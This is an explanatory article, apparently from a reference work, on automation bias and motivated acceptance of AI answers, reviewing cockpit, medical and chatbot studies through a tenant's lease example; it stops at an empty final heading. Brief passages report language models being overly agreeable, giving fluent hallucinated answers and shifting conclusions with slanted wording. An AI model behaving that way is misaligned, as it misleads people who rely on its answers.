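# Automation bias and wishful acceptance of AI answers

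## What it takes to judge an AI answer

People who ask AI systems questions have to decide whether to accept, check or reject the answers. That decision can be distorted by automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. It can also be distorted by motivated reasoning, which is reasoning shaped by a wish to reach a particular conclusion. Researchers first studied automation bias in aircraft cockpits and later in hospitals. Chatbots have brought it to everyday questions about money, health and law, where the person asking often hopes for a particular answer.

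Suppose a tenant wants to move out five months before her lease ends. She tells a chatbot which standard form her landlord used and asks whether it lets her leave early without penalty. The chatbot answers yes and says that clause 14 lets a tenant end the agreement on two months' notice. She hopes this is right because she has already found another flat. She can check the clause herself, since the lease is in her drawer.

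### Four outcomes

The chatbot's answer is right or wrong, and the tenant accepts it or rejects it.

| | She accepts the answer | She rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is right | She leaves and owes nothing | She stays, or pays for an exit that was free (underreliance) |
| The answer is wrong | She gives notice and owes the penalty (overreliance) | She avoids the penalty |

Overreliance is accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Reliance is appropriate when a person accepts a correct output or rejects a wrong one. These terms describe behavior, whereas trust is an attitude. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that people may have to rely on a system they do not much trust, and may trust a system highly because it agrees with them, without having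 assessed its advice.

People err both by rejecting correct AI advice and by accepting wrong advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports on teams who answered questions with AI help. The teams passed up correct advice in 3.9 per cent of the cases where it could have helped them, and they abandoned a correct answer because of wrong advice in 1.7 per cent of the cases where they had started with one. The second figure rose above 10 per cent when the AI systems agreed on a wrong answer.

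Fok and Weld (2023) object in *In Search of Verifiability* that this way of keeping score grades people on results they could not have foreseen. Two identical loan applications may draw the same recommendation from an AI system, yet one borrower repays and the other defaults. Accepting the recommendation then counts as appropriate reliance in the first case and overreliance in the second. Fok and Weld would rather grade the strategy, so that a person relies appropriately if she accepts the system's answer when she should expect it to do better than she would. By that standard, someone who is right 60 per cent of the time relies appropriately when she follows a system that is right 99.999 per cent of the time, even when it is wrong.

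For the tenant, that standard depends on what she could do herself. The chatbot's answer may well be better than her guess about a lease she hasn't read, but worse than her own reading of the clause, which would take her five minutes. Experimenters still mostly grade outcomes, since they chose the questions and know the answers. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 report overreliance as a separate measure.

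What the person thought beforehand also matters. If the tenant already believed that she could leave and the chatbot wrongly confirmed it, a count of outcomes would record overreliance, although the chatbot may have changed nothing. Ten of the 22 experiments therefore use a stricter approach from Schemmer and colleagues, which considers only cases where the person's first judgement or the advice was right, but not both. This approach requires a first judgement. In 20 of the 22 experiments, people gave one before they saw the advice, whereas the tenant asked the chatbot first.

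How often a person follows an AI system is a different matter from how well she picks the occasions. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define the reliance level as a conditional probability:

γ = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's own answer)

They compare it with the level of an ideally rational person who has the same information. Let R be the score that this ideal person can expect, B the score of the real one, and Rₘ the best score anyone could reach while following the AI exactly as often as the real person does. Then

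R − B = (R − Rₘ) + (Rₘ − B).

The first bracket is the loss from following the AI too often or too seldom. The second, which they name discrimination loss, comes from following it on the wrong occasions. (They divide both by the ideal person's gain over always following the better of the two advisers, human or machine, so that results from different experiments share a scale.)

An invented case shows why the split matters for wishful acceptance. A user and a chatbot disagree on ten yes-or-no questions. Each is right on five, and she could settle every question by checking the papers on her desk. She follows the chatbot five times, which is the ideal number, but she does so where she likes its answer, and only two of those five answers are right. She finishes with four correct out of ten, fewer than if she had followed the chatbot every time or never. Because her reliance level is ideal, the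 whole loss is discrimination loss, and a count of acceptances would miss the harm done by her wishes.

### Plausible answers, wanted answers and checking

An answer is plausible if reading it reveals no fault, whether or not it is correct. The tenant's answer is plausible because it names a clause and gives a coherent explanation. It could still be wrong in ways that rereading would not reveal. Her landlord may have struck clause 14 out of the standard form, or the clause may apply only after the first year. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, observe that a correct answer and a hallucinated one, meaning a plausible answer that is unfaithful to the relevant source or policy, can be equally fluent and confident. One of their cases is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information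 from its website's chatbot. The correct information was available elsewhere on the same site, just as the tenant's lease is available in her drawer.

A wanted answer is the one the user hopes is true, which may not be the one she expects. For example, the tenant may hope for a yes but expect a no because she remembers her landlord mentioning a fee.

Checking an answer means testing it against something else, such as a source, a calculation or a second expert, so rereading the chatbot's explanation does not count. How hard the check is depends a good deal on what the answer supplies. Fok and Weld use the example of a maze. If an AI system says only that the maze has a way out, the user must solve it herself or trust the answer. If the system also draws the path, she can quickly confirm it. Similarly, a tenant who is told that clause 14 of her lease lets her leave can read that clause. But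 a failed check does not prove that the conclusion is false. The maze may have an exit even if the drawn path runs through a wall, and if clause 14 is about pets, another clause may still let the tenant leave.

Supporting information that comes with a recommended decision can make people worse at judging an AI answer. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared tools meant to help people judge AI-generated answers, and participants missed errors when a language model both wrote the supporting information and recommended a decision.

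### Two decisions

The tenant has to decide whether to take the lease out of the drawer and, if she does, what the clause implies for the chatbot's answer. Bias can affect either decision. She may not check the lease because the chatbot seems to know about leases, or because she is pleased with the yes. Or she may read clause 14, which permits early departure with the landlord's consent, and mistake it for permission to leave, perhaps because the chatbot's explanation influenced how she read it, or perhaps because she wants to go. In each case she gives notice, and someone who saw only the notice could not tell which of these had happened.

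Blanchard and colleagues separate scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it, with or without success) and reliance (letting the answer affect the decision). A user may doubt an answer and rely on it anyway, or reject it without having found an error. All 18 studies they tabulate examine reliance, but only six examine verification and two examine scepticism. Most of this research can therefore show that people accepted a wrong answer, but not where the process failed.

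*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) reports an experiment that covers both decisions. The researchers gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions of fact and a chatbot whose initial answer was wrong on about half of them. Participants were free to look elsewhere, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. Of the participants, 82 opened sources other than AI on all six questions, and 63 did so on none. Whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference to whether they looked elsewhere, but participants who trusted chatbots more were less likely to consult anything outside the experiment's own chatbot.

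Looking things up helped less than one might expect. The number of ordinary web pages a participant visited did not predict accuracy. The number of other AI sources predicted accuracy across all questions, but not on the questions the chatbot got wrong, where checking is most needed. The study's design may account for some of this, because the researchers took the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results, so a search could easily turn up the same mistake. Checking an answer about a lease against the signed lease itself is a firmer test. Yazan and colleagues measured trust and familiarity with the topic, but not whether participants wanted an answer to be true. Few people would have a preference on questions such as whether elephants or dolphins were the first non-primates to recognise themselves in a mirror.

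### What language models change

Many earlier decision aids did one job, such as warning pilots about problems with the aircraft. A language model will answer almost any question, and Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, identifies two other properties that distinguish its advice. It comes with a fluent explanation, which makes it more credible, and its tone stays the same across subjects, so a user who has no procedure for checking answers on a given subject has little basis for judging them. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, add that such breadth can create an illusion that the model is competent at everything. They also note that models tend to be overly agreeable.

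The answer also depends on how the user puts the question. Okumura gave four commercial models statistics that showed a correlation but could not establish causation. When asked for academic scrutiny, the models held back from a causal conclusion in 91.7 to 100 per cent of trials, depending on the model. When asked for practical advice on the same statistics, they held back in only 6.7 to 18.3 per cent. A one-sentence request to reconsider the causal relationships restored this caution in 71.4 to 100 per cent of cases.

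Slanted wording can change AI answers to legal and medical questions. *FramingQA* (2026) tested nine open models on questions from law and other fields, slanting the wording while keeping the facts the same. A model could be accurate on each wording separately and still give different answers to different wordings. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) found that models' answers to medical questions agreed less often about the direction of the evidence when the questions were slanted, whether the language was technical or plain. Both studies tested models rather than the people reading the answers, so they did not measure desire. But they suggest that a user's hopes can affect an answer through the wording of the question. A tenant who asks for confirmation that she can leave early may get a different answer from one who asks what leaving early would cost.

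### Trust or hope

Suppose the chatbot had answered no. If the tenant simply trusts machines, she would accept either answer without checking her lease. If she is influenced by hoping for a yes, she would check the lease after a no but not after a yes. The question is whether wanting a particular answer makes its errors harder to catch, beyond the effect of trusting machines.

An experiment to test for wishful acceptance would have to vary what people hope for while holding constant their trust in the system and their expectations. Expectations are hard to separate from hopes. A tenant who checks her lease after an AI answers no to her question may do so because the answer disappointed her or because it surprised her.

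## Automation bias and deference to machines

The term automation bias comes from Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, psychologists who studied cockpit automation with NASA in the 1990s. *Automation bias*, a study they wrote with colleagues about pilots in computerised cockpits, uses the term for errors that people make when automated cues become a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", a heuristic being a mental shortcut. By this definition, a pilot who relies on the computer's message instead of checking the instruments can show automation bias even without thinking that the computer is infallible.

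The errors take two forms. A commission error is acting on a system's wrong advice, as when the tenant gives notice because the chatbot has misread clause 14. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. The tenant would make one if she asked the chatbot to list the costs of moving out early, it left out a cleaning charge, and she never looked for one in her lease. Alberdi (2009) gives the example of a radar operator who overlooks a target because the software has not highlighted it, although he would have spotted it unaided.

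As Alberdi notes, observers often attribute such misses to complacency, which means monitoring an automated system less than its reliability warrants. Automation bias instead concerns the decision a person makes after the system gives advice or gives none, and she can decide badly even after monitoring it attentively. Trust differs from both because it is an attitude. A pilot may trust her computer and still check it because her airline requires her to.

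### What an imperfect aid does to vigilance

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes five experiments. The first compared what people missed with an aid and without one, a comparison needed to show that the aid makes people miss things. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. Their main job was to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick. They also had to press the right button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. The eight flights contained 100 of these events.

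Half of the students also had an automated aid, which announced the events and told them which button to press. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on another six, so it was 94 per cent reliable in each respect. The students knew that it could fail in both ways and that the gauges and map on the same screen were always accurate.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it, who never received announcements, missed 0.18. Skitka counted pressing even a wrong button as noticing the event, so clumsy responses do not explain the difference. Students with the aid made more errors when it gave wrong instructions. They followed an average of 3.92 of the six, although they could have caught each one by glancing at the gauges or the map. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one student followed none.

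Yet the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. They gave about 11 more correct responses than the other group on the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, and about six fewer on the 12 that it mishandled. If they had kept behaving the same way, the aid would have stopped improving their overall score once it mishandled about a fifth of the events. A student who always followed the aid would have scored 88, almost the same as the aided group's average, even though that group also had a perfect source of information.

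Overrating the aid cannot be the whole cause, because on average the students underrated it. They put its reliability at about 81 per cent for announcements and 82 per cent for instructions. The more often a student thought the aid had given wrong instructions, the fewer omission errors (r = −0.35) and commission errors (r = −0.44) she had made. Skitka's prose describes the opposite relation, but the correlations in her table are clear. But the students gave these estimates after the flights, so anyone who had noticed several of the aid's mistakes would have made fewer errors and also thought less of it.

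The highest correlation was with a different attitude, the belief that the aid let students off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map. Students who agreed with this made more omission errors (r = 0.44) and more commission errors (r = 0.66). Skitka did not measure what students wanted to be true, and no student had any reason to hope that a particular gauge was in the red.

### Three routes to a commission error

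A person who obeys a computer's wrong instruction while an accurate gauge is on the screen may not have looked at the gauge, or may have looked and preferred the computer. Skitka tried to separate these explanations in three further experiments with a total of 200 students. The students read about an aircraft, a car or a nuclear power station whose computer and gauges disagreed. Each question stated how reliable the two sources were, so nobody could overlook the gauges.

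The average choices in the three experiments were 0.01, −0.01 and 0.04 on a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer). Individual students leaned one way or the other, but as a group they showed no preference for the machine. In the aircraft scenario, most students followed whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concludes that people who make commission errors have generally failed to check the other information available.

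Some commission errors may also come from a preference for acting over waiting, which would have little to do with machines. In the simulated flights, the aid always recommended an action, while the gauges generally indicated no action or a different one. Skitka therefore varied which source indicated action in the car and power station scenarios, and students leaned towards whichever source did. In the power station, the average choice was 0.36 when the computer recommended a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges indicated one.

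Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, recorded what busy operators do when they have to fetch a gauge reading themselves, which a question that shows the reading next to the computer's message cannot test. Engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a fault occurred, an automated aid diagnosed the cause. The student could accept the diagnosis at once or first click on tanks, flow meters and graphs to check it against the readings. Each click revealed a reading for ten seconds, so the researchers knew which readings every student had opened.

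In the first experiment, 18 students accepted the aid's first wrong diagnosis. Seven had not completed the necessary checks, but the other 11 had opened everything they needed to expose the mistake. Students who caught the mistake spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while those who accepted it spent no longer than usual. Manzey and colleagues suspected that some of the students who accepted it had looked at the readings without taking them in.

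The researchers tested this with another 88 students. They stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the last diagnosis, which was wrong, and asked what the readings had been. Eleven students had accepted the diagnosis, and they had come to do so in three different ways.

| Route | What the student did | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete cross-checking | Did not open all the necessary readings | 6 |
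| Looking without seeing | Opened every necessary reading but could not report them correctly | 4 |
| Discounting contrary evidence | Opened the readings, reported them correctly and accepted the diagnosis anyway | 1 |

Three of the four students classed as looking without seeing remembered a nitrogen flow as normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it had been much lower. This leaves some doubt about the classification, since a student who saw the low reading and dismissed it might later remember one that suited her decision. But only four of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis had trouble recalling what they had checked, which supports inattention as the explanation. Eleven errors are too few to show how common each cause is. Across both experiments, however, more than half of the students who accepted a wrong diagnosis had opened all the evidence against it, so Skitka's explanation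 accounts for only part of the problem.

If the tenant reads clause 14 and misses the words about the landlord's consent, she may also have looked at them without taking them in. She would still count as having checked in a record of the sources people open, like the one Yazan and colleagues kept with their browser extension.

### The attentional model

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on complacency and automation bias and proposed that attention explains much of each. They found that complacency arises when people do several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It affects both experts and novices, and simple practice does not remove it. In their model, the person, the situation and the system all affect how much attention goes to the underlying information. Someone who withdraws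 that attention either fails to collect the information or fails to take it in. This does no visible harm while the system is right. When the system fails, the same lapse leads to an omission error if the system gave no alert, or a commission error if it gave wrong advice.

Manzey and colleagues add two feedback loops to explain how the lapse develops. Each correct diagnosis raises trust and makes checking seem like wasted effort. Skipping a check has no bad consequences as long as the aid is right, so the habit reinforces itself. A failure has the opposite effect, and a stronger one. Nine of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, compared with two of the 44 who had seen one earlier failure.

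After an early failure, students' trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but their checking did not decline as their trust returned. They still opened 97.4 per cent of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0 per cent among students who had seen no early failure. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor measure of how much people check.

The evidence for the first loop is weaker. If a run of correct diagnoses makes people careless, students who had seen 20 of them should have accepted the wrong one more often than students who had seen five. The numbers who accepted it were five and six out of 44, so the longer run made no detectable difference. It is also unclear from Skitka's results where the attention goes. Her aided students kept the symbol on its target no better than the unaided students and found the session just as difficult, which suggests they were not neglecting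 the gauges to concentrate on the joystick.

People also tend to check less when checking takes more effort. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students checked nearly everything when a few clicks were enough. For complex faults, they also had to intervene in the system and watch the effect, and students whose aid carried out the repair automatically often skipped that step.

It is less clear whether an aid does more harm if it recommends an action than if it only describes the situation. Manzey and colleagues cite an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001), who gave pilots one of two aids for dealing with ice on the aircraft. One aid identified whether the ice was on the wing or the tail, and the other also recommended what to do. Pilots did better with either aid than with none when the aid was right, and worse when it was wrong. Wrong aids did more harm if they made recommendations.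 Manzey and colleagues themselves found that commission errors were about equally common whether the aid gave a diagnosis, added recommended actions or carried them out.

Loft (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, reports the same basic trade-off in air traffic control, where participants had to detect aircraft on conflicting paths. With a decision aid, they were more accurate than people working manually when the aid was right and made more errors when it was wrong.

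### Doctors and AI advice

Professionals show a similar pattern with AI advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard breast-screening scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system, and 12 of these suggestions were wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct rating for about 80 per cent of the mammograms when the suggestion was right, and for about 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced showed a smaller drop, from 82 to 46 per cent.

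A language model can give a doctor both a diagnosis and the reasoning behind it. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave six written cases with advice from ChatGPT to 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI, including how to evaluate its output. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Physicians given sound advice scored 84.9 per cent on average, and those given partly flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent.

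Nobody in that trial worked without the model, so the gap reflects both the bad advice that the second group received on three cases and the good advice that their colleagues had instead. A physician who caught every planted error and solved those cases alone might still have scored lower than a colleague who had help. The trial shows that training did not cancel the effect of flawed advice, but it does not show how much worse physicians did with that advice than they would have done without the model.

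*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews AI in diagnosis and includes a trial of AI-trained physicians among its nine main studies. Sánchez cautions that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or weak designs, which do not establish how large or lasting the effects are. The evidence of benefit is stronger for tasks such as finding a lesion in an image. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 5.0 under the standard procedure, and cut image-reading work by 44 per cent.

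Sánchez also describes a randomised trial in which physicians, if anything, relied too little on the machine. Those who could consult the language model GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on diagnostic reasoning and those who could not scored 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92 per cent. If the physicians had generally copied the model, their scores would have been higher. They may have rejected good answers or asked less useful questions than the researchers did.

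The trials by Dratsch and colleagues and by Qazi and colleagues varied whether the advice was right. They did not measure which diagnosis the doctors hoped for, and a doctor reading a written case has little reason to hope for any, unlike a doctor who would rather not give a patient bad news.

### When deference is reasonable

Some overreliance is the price of following a better judge, as Fok and Weld's objection to grading outcomes implies. Suppose that a person answers yes-or-no questions correctly with probability p and a system does so with probability q, and that their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and

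Pr(system right | they disagree) = q(1 − p) / [q(1 − p) + p(1 − q)].

If p is 0.6 and q is 0.9, this comes to 0.36/0.42, or about 86 per cent. The person will be right 90 per cent of the time if she always follows the system and 60 per cent if she never does. If she overrules it in a random half of their disagreements, she will be right 75 per cent of the time. To do better than 90 per cent, she needs some way to tell which disagreements are the system's mistakes, and feeling sure will not help her if she feels equally sure when she is wrong.

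Similar reasoning applies when the software highlights nothing. Suppose one radar screen in ten contains a target, and the software highlights 94 per cent of targets and nothing else. If a screen has no highlight, the chance that it contains a target falls from 10 per cent to about 0.7 per cent. An operator who then looks less carefully is responding sensibly to the evidence, although he will miss some targets.

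The philosopher Linda Zagzebski goes further in *Epistemic Authority* (2012), arguing that if a person has good reason to think an authority more likely to be right than she is, the authority's belief should replace her own reasons instead of being weighed alongside them. The arithmetic above gives this some support, since a person who keeps weighing her own reasons will sometimes overrule the better judge, and will usually be wrong when she does. Critics such as Jennifer Lackey reply that someone who has set her own reasons aside cannot notice when the authority says something absurd. If the chatbot told the tenant that clause 14 let her live in the flat rent-free, she would need her own judgement to object. This objection is especially strong for language models, because their accuracy varies from question to question while their tone, as Okumura observed, stays the same.

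Deference becomes a bias when a person doesn't use better evidence that is easily available. Skitka's students had such evidence in their gauges. Anyone who read them knew the answer, so p in the formula is practically 1, and an aid that contradicts her is almost certainly wrong. Reading the gauges did take some attention away from the joystick. But the unaided students noticed nearly all of the six critical events, and their tracking was not detectably worse than the aided students', so the aided students had enough attention to spare for the gauges.

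Where looking costs more, the cost has to count. A check that would settle the question is worth making if

(chance that the answer is wrong) × (cost of acting on a wrong answer) > cost of the check.

If the chatbot has a one in ten chance of being wrong and the penalty for leaving early is $2,000, spending five minutes reading the lease saves the tenant $200 on average. She can reasonably accept the same chatbot's answer about the origin of the word "landlord" without checking it.

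The calculation leaves out how regular deference affects the person's own ability. Sánchez reports a study of doctors who had begun to use AI routinely in colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. They became less likely to find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, when they worked without it. The share of these examinations in which they found at least one fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, but if the effect is real, a person who defers for good reasons may gradually lose the skill she needs to judge when to stop.

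The moral fault in automation bias depends on how the operator comes to follow the computer. An operator who follows it without checking an available gauge is negligent. An operator who reads the gauge, sees that it contradicts the computer and follows the computer anyway is at fault for a different reason, because she gives the computer more credit than its record supports and hands over a decision that her job assigns to her. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, only one of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis was clearly at fault in this second way.

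An operator who looks at the information without taking it in is harder to judge. She has followed the procedure and believes she has checked. She could perhaps have concentrated harder, but she is hard to blame for a lapse she had no way of noticing. Part of the responsibility arguably lies with whoever had her confirm one correct diagnosis after another and relied on her to catch the rare wrong one.

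### Aversion and appreciation

People may follow a machine's bad advice for reasons other than its being a machine. To show that they defer to it because it is a machine, a researcher has to compare its advice with the same advice from a person. Skitka instead compared an aid to no aid, and a computer to gauges. Her students might have neglected the gauges just as much if a human assistant had called out the events and been right equally often.

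Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) made the comparison in *Algorithm Appreciation*. Participants estimated quantities such as the weight of a person in a photograph, received advice and then gave a final estimate. The advice was the same for everyone, but some participants believed that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The researchers measured its influence as

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

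Weight of advice is the fraction of the distance a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice, so someone who guesses 160 pounds, hears 180 and settles on 170 has a weight of advice of 0.5. Participants gave the advice more weight when they thought an algorithm had produced it. This preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who made forecasts for a living gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

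Other experiments point the opposite way. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had participants choose whether to stake a payment on an algorithm's forecasts or a person's. Those who had watched the algorithm make forecasts, and therefore seen it make mistakes, chose it less often than those who had not, even when they had seen it outperform the human forecaster. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) compared algorithmic with human advice in public-sector decisions and found no general tendency to follow the algorithm more.

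These results do not fit easily with a general tendency to defer to machines. They are easier to reconcile with each other, because participants in *Algorithm Appreciation* used the algorithm's advice without first learning how accurate it was, whereas those in *Algorithm Aversion* saw it err. Manzey and colleagues observed a similar change within one group of students, whose trust rose while the aid's diagnoses were correct and dropped sharply after its first failure. People's preference for a machine's advice seems to depend heavily on whether they have seen the machine fail.

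Chatbot users often do not notice when an answer is wrong. The students in the life-support simulation learned that a diagnosis was wrong because the warning light stayed red after the repair. A tenant who acts on a wrong answer about her lease may not find out until weeks later, when the landlord sends a bill. If the chatbot instead wrongly tells her that she cannot end the lease early, she may pay five months' rent for an empty flat and never learn that she could have ended it.

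## Plausible answers and what makes people check them

A plausible wrong answer is hard to catch even for someone with no preference about the answer. Suppose the tenant shows the chatbot's answer about clause 14 to a friend who does not care whether she moves. The friend sees a clause number, a notice period and a clear explanation, and has no more reason than the tenant to suspect a mistake. If hoping for a yes makes the tenant less careful, that adds to a difficulty her friend also has.

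### Errors that reading does not reveal

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared tools for judging AI answers, which required wrong answers that looked right. They had a language model extract facts from articles about wildlife conservation, then do so again with instructions to make plausible mistakes. One article described an attempt to protect the nests of the capercaillie, a large grouse, by leaving food out for predators. In the correct version of the main finding, raids on nests fell from 53 to 22 per cent and the number of chicks per hen rose by 130 per cent. In the incorrect version, which is also fluent and gives precise figures, breeding success rose by 35 per cent and sightings of predators fell by 70 per cent.

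When a person answers fluently and in detail, that is some evidence of knowledge, because someone who has not read a lease will usually hesitate or stay vague when asked about it. A language model builds its answers from likely sequences of words, so it can give a wrong clause number as fluently as the right one. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which people trusted fluent, well-structured answers more, whether or not the facts were right. People also trusted answers with references more, even when the references were invented or irrelevant, but that trust typically fell once they looked the references up and found them wrong.

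A careful reader can spot a contradiction within an answer. But the friend, who has only the answer, can't compare it with the lease to see whether it misstates the terms.

Better models may make the remaining errors harder to notice. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, note that people's inclination to check may change as mistakes become fewer or subtler, and leave the question to future research. In an invented example, a chatbot gets 20 of 100 answers wrong, and 10 of the mistakes are noticeable on reading. A user who checks only the answers that look wrong accepts the other 10. An improved chatbot gets five of 100 wrong, and only one mistake is noticeable. The same user now accepts four wrong answers, so she is better off, but she notices a fifth of the errors instead of half. She also has less reason to check an answer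 that looks sound, since the chance that it is wrong has fallen from about 11 to 4 per cent.

### What people say prompts a check

Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their experience with ChatGPT. Of the 187 who used language models, 38 per cent said they always checked the answers, 51 per cent said they checked some of them and 11 per cent said they never did. A quarter decided whether to check based on how much a mistake would matter. One participant checked information for a university essay because it had to be correct. Others relied on their impression of the answer. One checked only if an answer seemed wrong or unclear, and another followed a gut feeling when an answer seemed strange.

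Kelley and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75 per cent said they checked at least sometimes and 24 per cent said they rarely or never did. Some checked because they had caught mistakes before, or because an error would embarrass them at work. Eleven per cent said they checked if a result looked suspicious or absurd, or contradicted what they knew.

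Common reasons people gave for not checking were that the task was unimportant or that checking would use up the time they had hoped to save. Some had checked at first but stopped as they came to trust the system, which is the feedback loop Manzey and colleagues proposed for automated aids.

Some of these reasons for checking work better than others against a plausible error. Someone who checks because a decision matters would look at the lease however convincing the chatbot sounded, but someone who checks only when an answer looks strange would not. Kelley and colleagues also warn that people who rely on suspicion may skip the check when an answer contains only errors that are hard to detect.

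Blanchard and colleagues also distinguish doubt that comes from something odd in an answer from doubt that comes from its subject. A tenant who knows that chatbots often misstate contract terms has reason to check clause 14 even if nothing in the answer looks odd. In one of the studies they review, by Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), people verified answers better after reading descriptions of where the AI system tended to fail. But none of the studies varied the subject of the answers to test whether people check answers on some subjects more closely than others.

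People who check an answer only when it contradicts what they know will also miss wrong answers that match their mistaken beliefs. This problem comes from what they already believe, but neither survey reports whether people check less when they are pleased with an answer.

### What people do

Self-reports of checking are hard to interpret. Ryser and colleagues cite a global survey in which 66 per cent of employees relied on AI output without verifying it, and another in which fewer than a third of users regularly checked. These figures look much worse than those from the two surveys above, but they need not conflict, because a person who checks one answer in twenty can truthfully say that she sometimes checks and that she has relied on answers without checking. People also mean different things by "checking". Some of Kelley's respondents described looking over the grammar and tone, which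 does not test whether an answer is true. Some of Ryser's participants said they always verified answers but admitted to relying uncritically on AI-written summaries.

Records of behaviour avoid these problems. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people were no more likely to look elsewhere when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. One would expect this if its wrong answers were as plausible as its right ones.

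Doubt does not always lead people to check an answer, either. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Liu and colleagues (2026), who planted false information in a language model's responses and logged the actions of 77 people as they used it to solve quizzes, summarise articles and plan trips. Participants who relied most on the model tended to copy whole paragraphs and to skip reading the task material first. They also accepted false information after hesitating over it.

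### Checking figures against a table

People miss many errors even when the evidence is on the screen. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 people ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table appeared below one value supposedly extracted by an AI, such as a company's emissions of a certain type in 2020. Participants had to say whether the value was correct. The researchers had chosen the values themselves and planted errors among them. The rules for deciding which value counted as correct were at the bottom of every screen.

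The researchers varied three things. When participants rejected a value, half of them also had to type in the correct one. Half saw correct values in the first three tables, and half saw wrong ones. Half could earn a bonus for being among the most accurate tenth. The researchers scored only the remaining seven tables, four of which had a wrong value.

Participants who had to type a correction rejected fewer values. They accepted more of the wrong ones, which the paper's abstract emphasises, but they also rejected fewer of the right ones, so they were no less accurate overall. Their accuracy was 68 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for those who only had to reject, and the difference disappeared once the researchers took participants' characteristics into account. Avoiding work probably explains part of this pattern. People who had to type the correct value may also have looked for it and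 found that the AI's value was right.

Calling a value correct saved participants the extra typing, which gave them a reason to prefer that verdict. In that limited sense, the experiment varied what people wanted. But they wanted to finish sooner, and none of them had a reason to hope that a company had emitted a particular amount, whereas a tenant who hopes she can leave early cares what the answer is.

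Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. At least a week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had completed a six-question survey about AI and automation. Those with less favourable views caught more of the wrong values and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more of the right ones. Participants who had not taken the survey performed much like those who viewed AI favourably. The survey measured a general attitude, which is closer to trust in machines than to a wish for a particular answer. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may have differed in some other way, such as being more careful.

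Neither the bonus nor the accuracy of the first three values made a meaningful difference. In the life-support simulation, by contrast, a single early failure made students less likely to accept a later wrong diagnosis, but those students learned of the failure from a warning light. Beck and colleagues describe no such signal, and a participant who overlooked the early errors would have had no reason to become more careful.

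How often people caught an error depended on what they had to do to see it. They caught 82 per cent of errors in which the value was misspelt or did not appear in the table, and about 77 per cent of those in which the value came from the wrong year or the wrong type of emissions. They caught 31 per cent of errors that they had to understand the rules to recognise. They spent on average 54 seconds on screens with a wrong value and 55 seconds on screens with a right one, so the errors do not seem to have made them look longer.

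The tenant's check could fail in a similar way. If she opens her lease and finds that clause 14 does mention two months' notice, she has ruled out the most obvious errors. But she may still miss that the clause applies only after the first year, especially if a different clause says so.

### When explanations help and when they persuade

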